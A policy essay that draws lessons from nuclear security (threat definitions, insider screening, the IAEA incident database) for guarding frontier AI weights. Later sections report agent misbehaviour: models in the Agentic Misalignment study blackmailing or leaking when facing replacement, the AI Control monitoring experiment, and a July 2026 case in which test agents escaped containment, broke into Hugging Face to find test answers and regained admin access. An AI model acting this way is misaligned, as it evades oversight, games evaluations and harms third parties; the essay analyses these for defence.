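The words "or other person" could also cover a foreign terrorist group, and an operator might then claim an exemption from much of the design basis threat. The NRC has not read the words that broadly. When it issued new threat descriptions in 2003, it said they represented the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face under existing law. Like the IAEA's test, this one depends on what the guards can do, not on whom the attackers work for.

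### The argument over aircraft

The attacks of September 2001 raised the question of who should protect reactors against a hijacked airliner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, how strict the NRC's security rules were became a significant issue in Congress, especially after those attacks. In 2004 a campaign group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, asked the NRC to add air attacks to the design basis threat. It suggested surrounding reactors with steel beams and cables that would break up an aircraft before it hit.

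The NRC left aircraft attacks out of its 2007 rule. It argued that airport security, air traffic authorities and the armed forces were responsible for preventing them, while operators should prepare to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, challenged the decision and lost in a federal appeals court in 2009. That year the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash, but did not extend the requirement to existing plants.

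A government should check that it can do its part, as two German court rulings show. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board. The state was still responsible for stopping such an aircraft but had lost one way of doing so, which made the strength of any building it might hit more important. In 2013 another court annulled the licence of a spent fuel store at Brunsbüttel, partly because the authorities had not properly examined the possibility of a deliberate crash by an Airbus A380.

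The American compromise is sensible in principle. It makes the state responsible for stopping an attack and the operator responsible for limiting its harm. It is weakest at existing plants, whose designers did not have to plan for such a crash.

### When the attacker is an army

Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, on 4 March 2022. Ukrainian national guardsmen fought them, and a training building caught fire. The plant's Ukrainian staff then had to keep six reactors safe while armed soldiers controlled the site.

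The attack left little of the normal security system working. Ukraine's state nuclear company still held the licence but no longer controlled the plant, and the Ukrainian regulator could not carry out normal inspections. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, moved into the plant. IAEA experts have been stationed there since September 2022, but they can only observe, report and advise, and have no power to make soldiers leave.

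The greatest danger came from damage outside the fence, which stronger doors or more guards would not have prevented. Even after shutdown, the reactors and spent fuel need electricity for cooling, and fighting repeatedly cut the power lines. In autumn 2025 the plant depended on diesel generators for about a month, until a local ceasefire let crews repair a line.

The amended Convention on physical protection leaves what armed forces do in an armed conflict to the laws of war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection from attack, with exceptions. The protection of the Zaporizhzhia plant therefore depended mostly on diplomacy and military decisions, which neither the operator nor its regulator controlled.

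If an army were about to capture a data centre, an AI developer that had encrypted its model weights could destroy the keys at that site and keep a copy elsewhere. A reactor operator has no equivalent way to get rid of its fuel. But the developer's staff would have to act before soldiers reached machines on which the weights were in use. Destroying the keys also would not protect research secrets, because an occupying force could question the researchers.

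### Spies as the ordinary attackers

States wrote the rules on physical protection mainly with terrorists and criminals in mind, so those rules treat an attack by another state as exceptional. Frontier AI developers ordinarily face attacks by states, and Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft SL5 standard around that threat. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

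A legislature that copied section 50.13 for AI could therefore excuse developers from defending against the attackers who matter most. The copied rule might also lead to long disputes over whether a country that spies on American companies in peacetime is an "enemy".

A line based on the attacker's identity is also hard to apply to network intrusions. People can usually recognise an invading army, but a security team that finds an intruder on its network may need weeks to learn whether a government sent them, if it ever does. The team has to respond at once either way. A line based on the attacker's capability avoids this problem, though the state would have to move it as AI gave criminals abilities that only governments used to have.

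Even if the line were well placed, most of the government's help would have to come before the attack, because the state could not take over the defence as it might at a nuclear site. An intruder with a fast connection can copy the weights within hours, and the developer's own staff know best which connections to cut. Government specialists who arrived the next morning could investigate, but not get the weights back.

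For AI, it would be better for the developer and the government to divide responsibility by task than by attacker. The developer would run its network and defend it against everyone, including foreign states, and the government would supply whatever the company could not obtain for itself. This reverses the IAEA's arrangement for the strongest attackers, in which the state leads and the operator assists.

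Developers now mostly decide for themselves which attackers their safeguards should stop, as Anthropic did when it put some attacks by states out of scope for its current safeguards. This resembles setting a design basis threat, except that no government appears to have accepted responsibility for the attackers the company left out.

Data centres abroad complicate the division further. A state is responsible for nuclear material on its territory, but a government that hosts an American company's data centre may want the weights for itself. The developer would then need help from its home government against the state that controls the local police, power supply and building permits.

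### What a government could supply

RAND limited its study to measures that AI companies could take themselves. Thiergart and colleagues go a little further. They call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but leave open whether it would be enough for SL5. If it is not, they suggest that developers might seek classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers.

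The table sets out the main kinds of help and what a government would probably ask for in return.

| Help | What the government can do that a company cannot | What it might want in return |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Learn of an operation while foreign spies are still planning it | Data on intrusions, and limits on who may read its warnings |
| Vetting | Check police and intelligence records | A say in who gets access to the weights |
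| Counter-intelligence | Follow suspected spies, obtain warrants and make arrests | Access to offices, messages and staff |
| Secure sites | Test rooms against secret methods of eavesdropping | A right to inspect the site and approve changes |
| Hardware checks | Compare equipment with known cases of foreign tampering | A say in which suppliers the developer uses |

Intelligence would probably be the most valuable of these, because it helps a company know where to look. It is also hard to share, since a warning that a particular engineer's laptop is compromised might reveal how the agency found out. Counter-intelligence is the clearest example of a task that only a government can finish. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive conference room. OpenAI could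 have dismissed the engineer but had no power to prosecute.

American defence contractors already have such a bargain. The government clears their staff and approves their secure sites. In return, contractors follow its security manual, accept inspections and limit foreign influence over their companies. But the programme protects classified information, and a commercial model's weights are not usually classified. A developer could bring a special military model under the programme by signing a classified contract, but the commercial model it was made from might still not be covered. Extending the programme to commercial weights would probably require either classifying them, with the drawbacks described earlier, or passing a new law.

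### Help in place by December 2026

American developers had several agreements with the government by late 2026, but the published ones mostly covered testing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to give the government access to their models.

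The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a broader system. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this system to create compulsory licensing. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws.

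One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its specific instructions directs an agency to help a developer guard its weights. The closest provision requires the government to protect models it has access to.

Later announcements leave much the same gap:

- In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme.
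- In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency publicly warned about Chinese distillation of American models, according to Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. This is useful intelligence, but anyone can read it, so it probably leaves out the most sensitive details.
- At the end of September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation.
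- On 15 October a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The NSA's December statement is the clearest public sign of direct help, though the agency did not say whether it was offering secret warnings, inspections of data centres or something else. Much of this help would have to stay secret to be useful, so the lack of detail doesn't show that the government is providing little help. But without more detail, outsiders can't tell what the government has taken on.

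VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the encryption research, so the pause in that research suggests that the government does not fully trust the companies' defences. Stopping work that nobody can guard well enough is a reasonable emergency measure, but it does not protect the weights and research that already exist.

AI companies have been hiring people with intelligence experience. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has also hired from the intelligence agencies, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Former officials know how spies work, but they lose their legal powers and their access to new intelligence when they leave government.

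### The risk that the government misuses its access

A government that helps guard a model may also want to use it in ways the developer objects to. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over safety limits the company wanted in its government contracts. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work, while the NSA and others kept working with it. If Anthropic had depended on the Pentagon for warnings about foreign spies, it would have found the Pentagon's terms much harder to refuse.

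Secret decisions make such pressure hard to resist. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA designates models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer cannot opt out of the designation, although it can decline to hand over its model.

An intelligence agency may also use what it learns for its own operations. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed NSA staff intercepting shipments of network equipment to install surveillance devices. An agency with that experience would be very good at finding tampered hardware, but a developer would have reason to worry about letting it handle the chips.

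Finally, anything a government holds is another target for thieves. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, which other attackers soon used. A developer that gave an agency a copy of its weights might be less secure as a result, even if the agency behaved perfectly.

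These objections are strongest against giving the government its own copy of a model, and much weaker against accepting warnings or letting officials inspect a building. Agencies could test a model on the developer's machines, and both sides could keep a record of the tests. A separate agreement on protection could forbid officials to withdraw security help because of a dispute over military contracts, and let an auditor with access to secrets check their compliance. The developer would still have to trust the government to some extent, because an agency could withhold a warning without the developer ever finding out.

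## Insiders and checks on trustworthiness

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (Implementing Guide No. 8-G, current edition 2020) counts government inspectors as potential insiders, along with contractors, suppliers, emergency crews and the operator's own staff at every level. Inspectors have to get past a nuclear site's defences to do their work, so they could help someone steal from it.

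Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders. They may have access to rooms, material or computers, and can sometimes use the computers from home. They may have the authority to approve a transfer or give orders. They may also know how the alarms and stock records work. One advantage can be enough, since a manager at headquarters who seldom visits the site could, for example, issue a false delivery order.

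The IAEA sorts insiders by what they are willing to do, because this affects which defences work.

| Type | What the person does | What tends to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an attacker without realising it, for example by clicking a malicious link | Training, and limits on what one account can do |
| Passive | Only passes on information | A high chance of identification |
| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit to steal, disable alarms or open doors | A high chance of identification, or a challenge from a colleague |
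| Active, violent | Does the same, but will also use force | The armed response that would meet an outside attacker |

A non-violent insider might risk setting off an alarm but probably would not risk being recognised. Cameras and access records can therefore deter such an insider even when nobody is watching live.

Timing a raid, as in the earlier example where guards had 14 minutes to reach the thieves, works poorly against insiders because insiders can spread the steps of a theft over months, do them in any order, and wait after each one to see whether anyone reacts.

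### Preventive and protective measures

Preventive measures reduce the number of potential insiders and their opportunities. Protective measures detect, delay or stop an act that has already begun, or limit its harm.

The best-known preventive measure is the trustworthiness determination. Before giving someone access, the employer confirms their identity and work history and then assesses their honesty and reliability, perhaps using criminal and financial records and references. The assessor looks for possible motives, such as debt, addiction or a desire for revenge, and for anything a blackmailer could use.

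People change after they are hired, so the IAEA advises operators to repeat trustworthiness assessments, most often for those with the most access, such as network administrators. Between assessments, managers should report worrying behaviour. The operator might temporarily restrict a struggling employee's access and offer help with problems such as debt or illness.

Separation of duties limits what any one person can do. At a uranium store, for instance, one employee could approve a removal, another fetch the material and a third keep the stock record. A thief would then need accomplices or have to act outside their normal job, which colleagues might notice.

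The two-person rule, which operators can use in the inner areas of Category I sites, requires each person to have a clear view of the other and of the material, and to know enough about the work to recognise a wrong action. The IAEA also advises managers to rotate the pairs, because old friends may stop checking each other.

No. 8-G does not explain in detail how to decide who is trustworthy. The IAEA's *The Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (2020) set out plans for a separate publication on this, with the working number NST065 and a target date of 2023. The outline covered consent, appeals, protection for whistle-blowers, and the treatment of foreign staff, contractors and students. The finished guidance, the IAEA's *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme for Nuclear Security* (2026), appears to have come out in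 July 2026. Booksellers list it at 52 pages and say it covers access to digital assets, including remote access.

### Slow theft

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in more than 20 small thefts. The institute's accounts allowed for some loss during processing, and Smirnov stayed within that allowance. The police found the uranium by chance, after arresting him with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. Each theft was small enough for Category III, but the total reached Category II.

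Material accounting can catch such a thief if the operator adds up small discrepancies over time. Suppose a plant's monthly measurements are typically off by 100 g in either direction, and an employee steals 60 g a month. The theft would be hard to see in any single month. After two years the employee would have taken 1,440 g. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error in the two-year total would be only about 490 g, so the loss would be fairly conspicuous.

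Repeated theft also gives searches more chances to find the material. If each search has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, a thief who carries some out 25 times has about a 72 per cent chance of being caught.

An AI developer could add up the data that each employee sends out, since copying model weights leaves the originals in place and creates no shortage to measure. A year's total might look unusual even if a few files a week looked normal. This method would cause some false alarms because some jobs involve moving a lot of data.

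### The sabotage of Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a reactor near Antwerp in Belgium, and drained the lubricating oil from its steam turbine. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that 65,000 litres drained out in 37 minutes. The plant shut down automatically, but the turbine could not stop in time and its shaft seized.

Ten years later, BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, reported that repairs and lost production had cost just under €140 million. The saboteur had turned the valve's indicator so that it still showed "closed". The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor was not damaged.

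Belgium's nuclear regulator soon concluded that a worker had probably done it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014), but investigators never identified the person. BRF reports that the plant had not systematically matched each employee's access card to the areas they needed, and had too few cameras near the valve. Too many people could have reached the valve, and the authorities closed the case in 2022.

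Tighter access rules would have given fewer people the opportunity and left investigators with fewer suspects. The regulator afterwards imposed stricter measures on all Belgian nuclear power stations, as The Brussels Times reported in *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*.

The case also shows a limit of grading protection by radiological harm. Damage to the turbine risked little or no release of radiation, so this method would give the turbine low priority, even though its loss kept a large reactor out of service for months. Similarly, a developer that guards only its finished weights might neglect the systems its training runs depend on.

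The plant may have had warnings. Alex Polfliet, a Belgian energy expert, wrote in a book on the case that there were two attempts to sabotage pumps there in the weeks before. He also says that two employees left in 2012 to join Islamic State in Syria. Neither claim identifies the saboteur, and BRF notes that Polfliet has long worked with environmental groups. But if his account of the pumps is correct, the plant had weeks to restrict access.

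### Why organisations miss warnings

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) collects cases of betrayal from nuclear sites and elsewhere. Matthew Bunn, who also co-wrote the more ambitious proposals for Revision 6, wrote it with the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. They found that organisations often had evidence of a problem and failed to act on it.

One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Colleagues had heard Hasan defend suicide bombing, but supervisors still wrote him favourable evaluations. Investigators in San Diego saw some of his messages to an extremist preacher and passed them to a team in Washington. The team checked his personnel file, found the good evaluations and decided not to interview him.

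Several ordinary habits contribute to such failures:

- Managers assume that a serious insider threat could not arise in their own organisation, or that the background check has dealt with it.
- Colleagues don't want to ruin someone's career over a suspicion, and a manager who reports a valuable employee may lose them.
- Different offices hold different pieces of the evidence, and each assumes that another is following it up.
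- Staff skip security rules that slow their work, so a real violation looks like everyone else's shortcut.

Bunn and Sagan's evidence is weakened by starting from cases that ended badly. Many employees hold odd opinions, quarrel with a manager or fall into debt without harming anyone, and no one writes case studies about them. The cases are better evidence for sharing reports within an organisation than for treating any particular behaviour as a sign of betrayal.

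### How far screening can be trusted

Betrayal is so rare that even a fairly accurate test mostly flags innocent people. In 2003 the US National Research Council illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary employees, of whom ten were spies. On generous assumptions, a lie detector set to catch eight of the ten spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees, or roughly 200 for each spy caught.

It is also hard to learn whether screening works. Employers seldom find out what a rejected applicant would have done, and they may never discover a spy who passes. The IAEA concedes that preventive measures are hard to evaluate quantitatively. It suggests testing whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. These tests are sensible, but they don't measure how many betrayals the procedures prevent.

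The IAEA notes that national laws may also restrict what an employer can check. American law, for example, bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff. Privacy helps security too, because employees who expect punishment for admitting to debt or depression will hide it.

An insider programme can also be misused. An engineer who complains about skipped safety tests might look "disgruntled" to a security team that reports to the managers responsible. Someone outside that chain of command should hear appeals, and a lawful report to a regulator should not count as a warning sign.

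Screening is still worth doing for jobs with a lot of access, because it is cheap compared with the possible loss and will exclude some obvious risks. But a developer should design its systems assuming that someone dishonest has passed the screening.

### Theft by staff at AI companies

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

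According to the indictment, Google noticed further uploads in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Later that month he downloaded the earlier material to his own computer and resigned. Google discovered the full extent of the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company.

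In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the theft conviction. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, including the company he founded.

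If the judge's description is right, the case is more worrying for AI developers, because a disorganised thief kept copying for about a year. A check in 2019 could hardly have revealed a theft that began three years later. Google would have had a better chance of catching it by adding up the uploads or connecting them with Ding's outside business.

Other cases, including that of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room, are still allegations. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that the engineer had copied its trade secrets. These cases, like Ding's, involve research and business secrets. None of the public allegations centres on the theft of a frontier model's weights, perhaps partly because such a theft is hard to detect.

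### How many people can reach the weights

A developer can reduce the risk to weights by giving fewer people access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63 per cent with 1,000 such people and about 2 per cent with 20. Nobody knows the true figure for each person, but the comparison explains why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people.

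Requiring two people to approve access also helps, if they are not working together. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted such a rule for its model weights, though its safeguards are still not intended to stop sophisticated insiders.

A developer could protect research secrets by dividing a large project so that most staff know only one part, as nuclear operators divide information about a site. This would probably slow the research, and the staff who combine the parts would still know nearly everything.

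### Vetting an international workforce

MacroPolo, an American research group, found that about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and a similar share had earned theirs in the United States. A rule that excluded foreign nationals would therefore remove many of the people who build the models. It would also miss citizens who steal for money or out of resentment.

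Suspicion based on nationality does harm even without a formal ban. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics complained of ethnic bias. Researchers who feel under suspicion may leave, perhaps for the country the government hoped to keep the technology from.

A company sees its employees' daily work, while a government can check intelligence files but might reject people for reasons it won't explain.

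At American nuclear power plants, the operator and the government share the checks, which is a useful compromise. Under section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator obtains the applicant's consent, checks their history and arranges a psychological assessment, while the FBI checks criminal records. The operator then decides whether to grant access, keeps observing the behaviour of those it admits and must offer a review to anyone it refuses.

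AI developers could use much the same procedure for the people, at most a few hundred, who can affect the protection of frontier weights. The government could also check intelligence records on people in the most sensitive of these jobs. Other researchers could go through ordinary hiring checks and have technical limits on their access. The IAEA treats coercion as a danger to the employee as well as a motive for theft, so an employee from a country where the police could threaten their family should be able to report pressure without losing their job.

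### AI agents with staff-like access

Developers now give AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) some of the access an engineer would have. An agent can have the three advantages the IAEA attributes to insiders: access to a code library, authority to start a job and information about the company's systems. But the IAEA defines an insider as an "individual" who could commit or facilitate criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, a definition evidently written with people in mind.

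It still makes sense to treat agents as insiders when limiting access. An agent might misuse its access because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document it reads, much as a fraudulent email can deceive an employee. It might also take a harmful action that no outsider requested. Anthropic tested this second possibility in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), using 16 models in fictional companies. Models from every developer in the study sometimes blackmailed people or leaked information when their goals conflicted with the company's plans or they were told they would be replaced. The scenarios were artificial and left few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen at work. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's real systems.

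The nuclear measures carry over unevenly.

| Measure for employees | Closest counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Background check | None, though developers can test the model before using it |
| Continued observation | A log of every action, which people or other software can review |
| Separation of duties | Separate agents and accounts for writing, approving and running code |
| Two-person rule | Approval by a person, or a check by a different model |
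| Threat of punishment | None that developers can rely on |
| Cancelling access when someone leaves | Deleting the agent's credentials when its task ends |

Testing an AI agent before use is a poor substitute for a background check because the agent has no personal history independent of its training. Its behaviour may also change with its instructions and tools, or if the model detects that it is being tested. However, a developer can test the same model in thousands of situations, which would be impossible with a job applicant.

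Agents can be observed more thoroughly than people. A developer can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's private life, as long as the records don't expose customers' data. But somebody has to review the records, and an agent can do a great deal before that review starts.

The two-person rule needs the most care because two copies of the same model may share a fault, so one copy's approval of another's work is weak evidence that the work is safe. A different model is a better checker. In *AI Control* (2023), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested this by instructing GPT-4 to hide flaws in some of the programs it wrote, using the weaker GPT-3.5 to rate how suspicious each program looked, and sending the most suspicious ones to people for review. This worked better than simpler checks, although the models were far less capable than today's.

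People cannot approve every request an AI agent makes. If 1,000 agents each made ten requests an hour, and each request took 30 seconds to check, the developer would need 84 people reviewing continuously. Those reviewers would soon start approving requests without reading them. The developer should reserve human approval for rare and serious actions, such as copying weights or changing who has access to them, and use automatic limits to block everything an agent does not need for its task.

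An AI version of No. 8-G could define an insider as any person or software agent that could use authorised access to compromise security, whether or not anyone can prove intent. Each agent should have its own account, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of the employee who started it. The employee should remain responsible for the access the agent receives. Otherwise a developer investigating a breach could have thousands of suspect accounts, much as the investigators at Doel had too many suspects to establish who opened the valve.

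## Sharing security incidents in confidence

Many states use the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database to tell one another when material goes missing, though they rarely share how they guard their nuclear sites. The agency set up the database in 1995 after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. It covers any nuclear or other radioactive material that is "out of regulatory control", from smuggled uranium to a lost hospital source or a contaminated pipe in a scrapyard. States can also report failed attempts and scams in which someone offers harmless material as uranium.

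### What a report contains and who reads it

Reporting to the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) is voluntary, even for states that have joined it. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023) explain that each participating state names a point of contact, who gathers information from the regulator, police, customs and companies, and decides with them what to report to the agency.

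The report has two parts. Part 1 gives the date, place and type of incident, the material involved, and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened and may cover the thieves' intent or the state of the police investigation. It should not name anyone. The reporting state also puts the incident in one of three groups, which the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* page defines. Group I incidents have a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking, malicious use or fraud. Group II is for cases where the state can't tell whether there is a connection, and Group III is for cases where there probably isn't one.

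| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Participating states | Both parts, unless the reporting state restricts Part 2 |
| The IAEA's safeguards and emergency staff | The same as participating states |
| International organisations such as INTERPOL | Part 1 only |
| States that have not joined | Nothing, although they may send in reports |
| The public | Totals and trends |

A state that restricts Part 2 hides it from every other state. To inform its neighbours but not a rival, it would have to contact the neighbours directly. No more than five people in each country can log in. They may pass reports to other officials who need them, but their government should not publish another state's report without that state's consent.

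The IAEA encourages states to report within 24 hours if possible, but says they rarely do. They can update a report later, for example when a laboratory has identified the material. The agency runs a separate, round-the-clock system for radiation emergencies. The Database is more useful for slower work. A customs officer who seizes an unlabelled container could ask the point of contact to compare its markings with those in earlier theft reports. States can also use the reports when they write their threat assessments.

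### What the figures can show

The Database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to IAEA figures released in March 2026. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. Another 3,147 probably had no such link, and the remaining 1,120 were unclear. Only about 14 per cent of all incidents involved nuclear material. The last seizure of kilograms of potentially weapon-usable material was in 1994.

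There were 730 thefts or attempted thefts, of which almost 55 per cent happened during authorised transport, as Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports. Over the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. In more than 59 per cent of the transport cases nobody has recovered the material, which works out at about 240 cases. (Nuclear News gives about 400, but that is roughly the number of all the thefts in transport.)

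A country with one theft every few years could not have found this pattern alone. The pattern gives regulators a good reason to look at how their carriers park and lock their lorries, but it does not show that material is more at risk on the road than in storage. The IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments a year, while reported thefts in transport average about 12 a year. Transport's share of thefts could also have risen because security at fixed sites improved.

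The yearly totals are harder to interpret. The IAEA (2024) counted 168 incidents from 31 states in 2023, and the IAEA (2025) counted 147 from 32 states in 2024. In 2025 the number rose to 236, from 34 of the 145 participating states. The agency attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Each year's figure added to the previous running total equals the next running total, so the agency appears to count incidents in the year they are reported rather than the year they occurred. One country reporting a backlog of old cases can therefore make it look as if incidents have increased sharply.

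Better detection can have the same effect. Suppose a country has 100 thefts and losses a year, notices 30 per cent of them and reports half of those, making 15 reports. It then installs detectors at its scrapyards and notices 60 per cent. Even if thefts and losses fall to 80, it will make 24 reports if it still reports half of those it notices.

For the same reason, the figures do not reliably show which states are careless. The 111 participating states that reported nothing in 2025 may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them. No one can work out the total amount of material stolen, either. Police discovered Smirnov's thefts at Podolsk only because they were looking for stolen batteries, and Physics Today notes that the number of successful sales is unknown.

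### Why states report or stay silent

A state that reports a theft of nuclear material is more likely to recover it, because border guards elsewhere will know what to look for. But most of the benefit of membership comes from reading other states' reports, and a state can do that for years without contributing any.

But reporting an incident can embarrass the regulator, interfere with a prosecution or reveal classified information. The IAEA has reduced these risks by letting states restrict Part 2 and by publishing only aggregate statistics. It also offers a shorter form for frequent, minor incidents. States still fail to report some incidents unintentionally, because police may tell only the courts about a case and the point of contact never hears of it.

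The IAEA could make access conditional on reporting, but it would struggle to tell states that hide incidents from states that have none. It would also risk cutting off countries with weak detection, which may need the warnings most. Voluntary reporting has at least kept 145 states in the system, although fewer than a quarter of them reported anything in 2025.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good case for judging what a similar channel could do for AI. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards off, when agents escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

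| Date | What happened | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. | OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI found that someone had taken over an internal software store, and shut it down. | OpenAI told the store's supplier about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing the day after. |
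| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. | It knew the attacker was an AI system, but not whose. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data. | Neither company knew of the link. |
| 19 July | A third alert went off at OpenAI. | OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. |
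| 20 July | The companies compared stolen credentials and found that some matched. | Both now knew. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. | Everyone knew. |

A fair amount of information became public after that. Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Fortune (2026) contrasts that 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI added to its own announcement, and describes heavy pressure on OpenAI to share more. The technical report came later.

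A confidential channel would probably have helped most between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face's investigators found the network name of OpenAI's software store and an outside storage account that the agents had used. If they had these details by 16 July, which is unclear, they could have sent them to every large developer that day. OpenAI could then have searched its own records and perhaps recognised its agents four days sooner. This would have been too late for Hugging Face, but it might have stopped agents in another test from regaining administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July with keys left over from the earlier attack.

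It is less certain that a report from OpenAI in late June or early July would have protected anyone. It could have warned other developers that agents were leaving each other messages and attacking the systems meant to contain them. But it would not have identified Hugging Face as the next target, and the agents later escaped through a flaw OpenAI had not yet found. The incident response leaders also did not realise at the time how significant the messages were. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

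A company can't share a warning that nobody there has recognised, so the reporting rule would need to cover near misses as well as completed break-ins, just as the Database covers failed thefts. For instance, a developer might have to report any agent that gains administrator access nobody gave it, even if the agent never leaves the company's network. That requirement would have covered the 5 July discovery.

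Hugging Face also needed access to AI models, which members of a channel could arrange in advance. Its investigators wanted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. A channel that had already checked its members' identities could have given the investigators such access on the first day.

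Some information had to be public. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens, and a private list of security teams could not have reached them. Its chief executive went further and called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A developer could easily use a confidential report as an excuse not to tell its customers, so the rules should say that filing such a report does not replace telling them.

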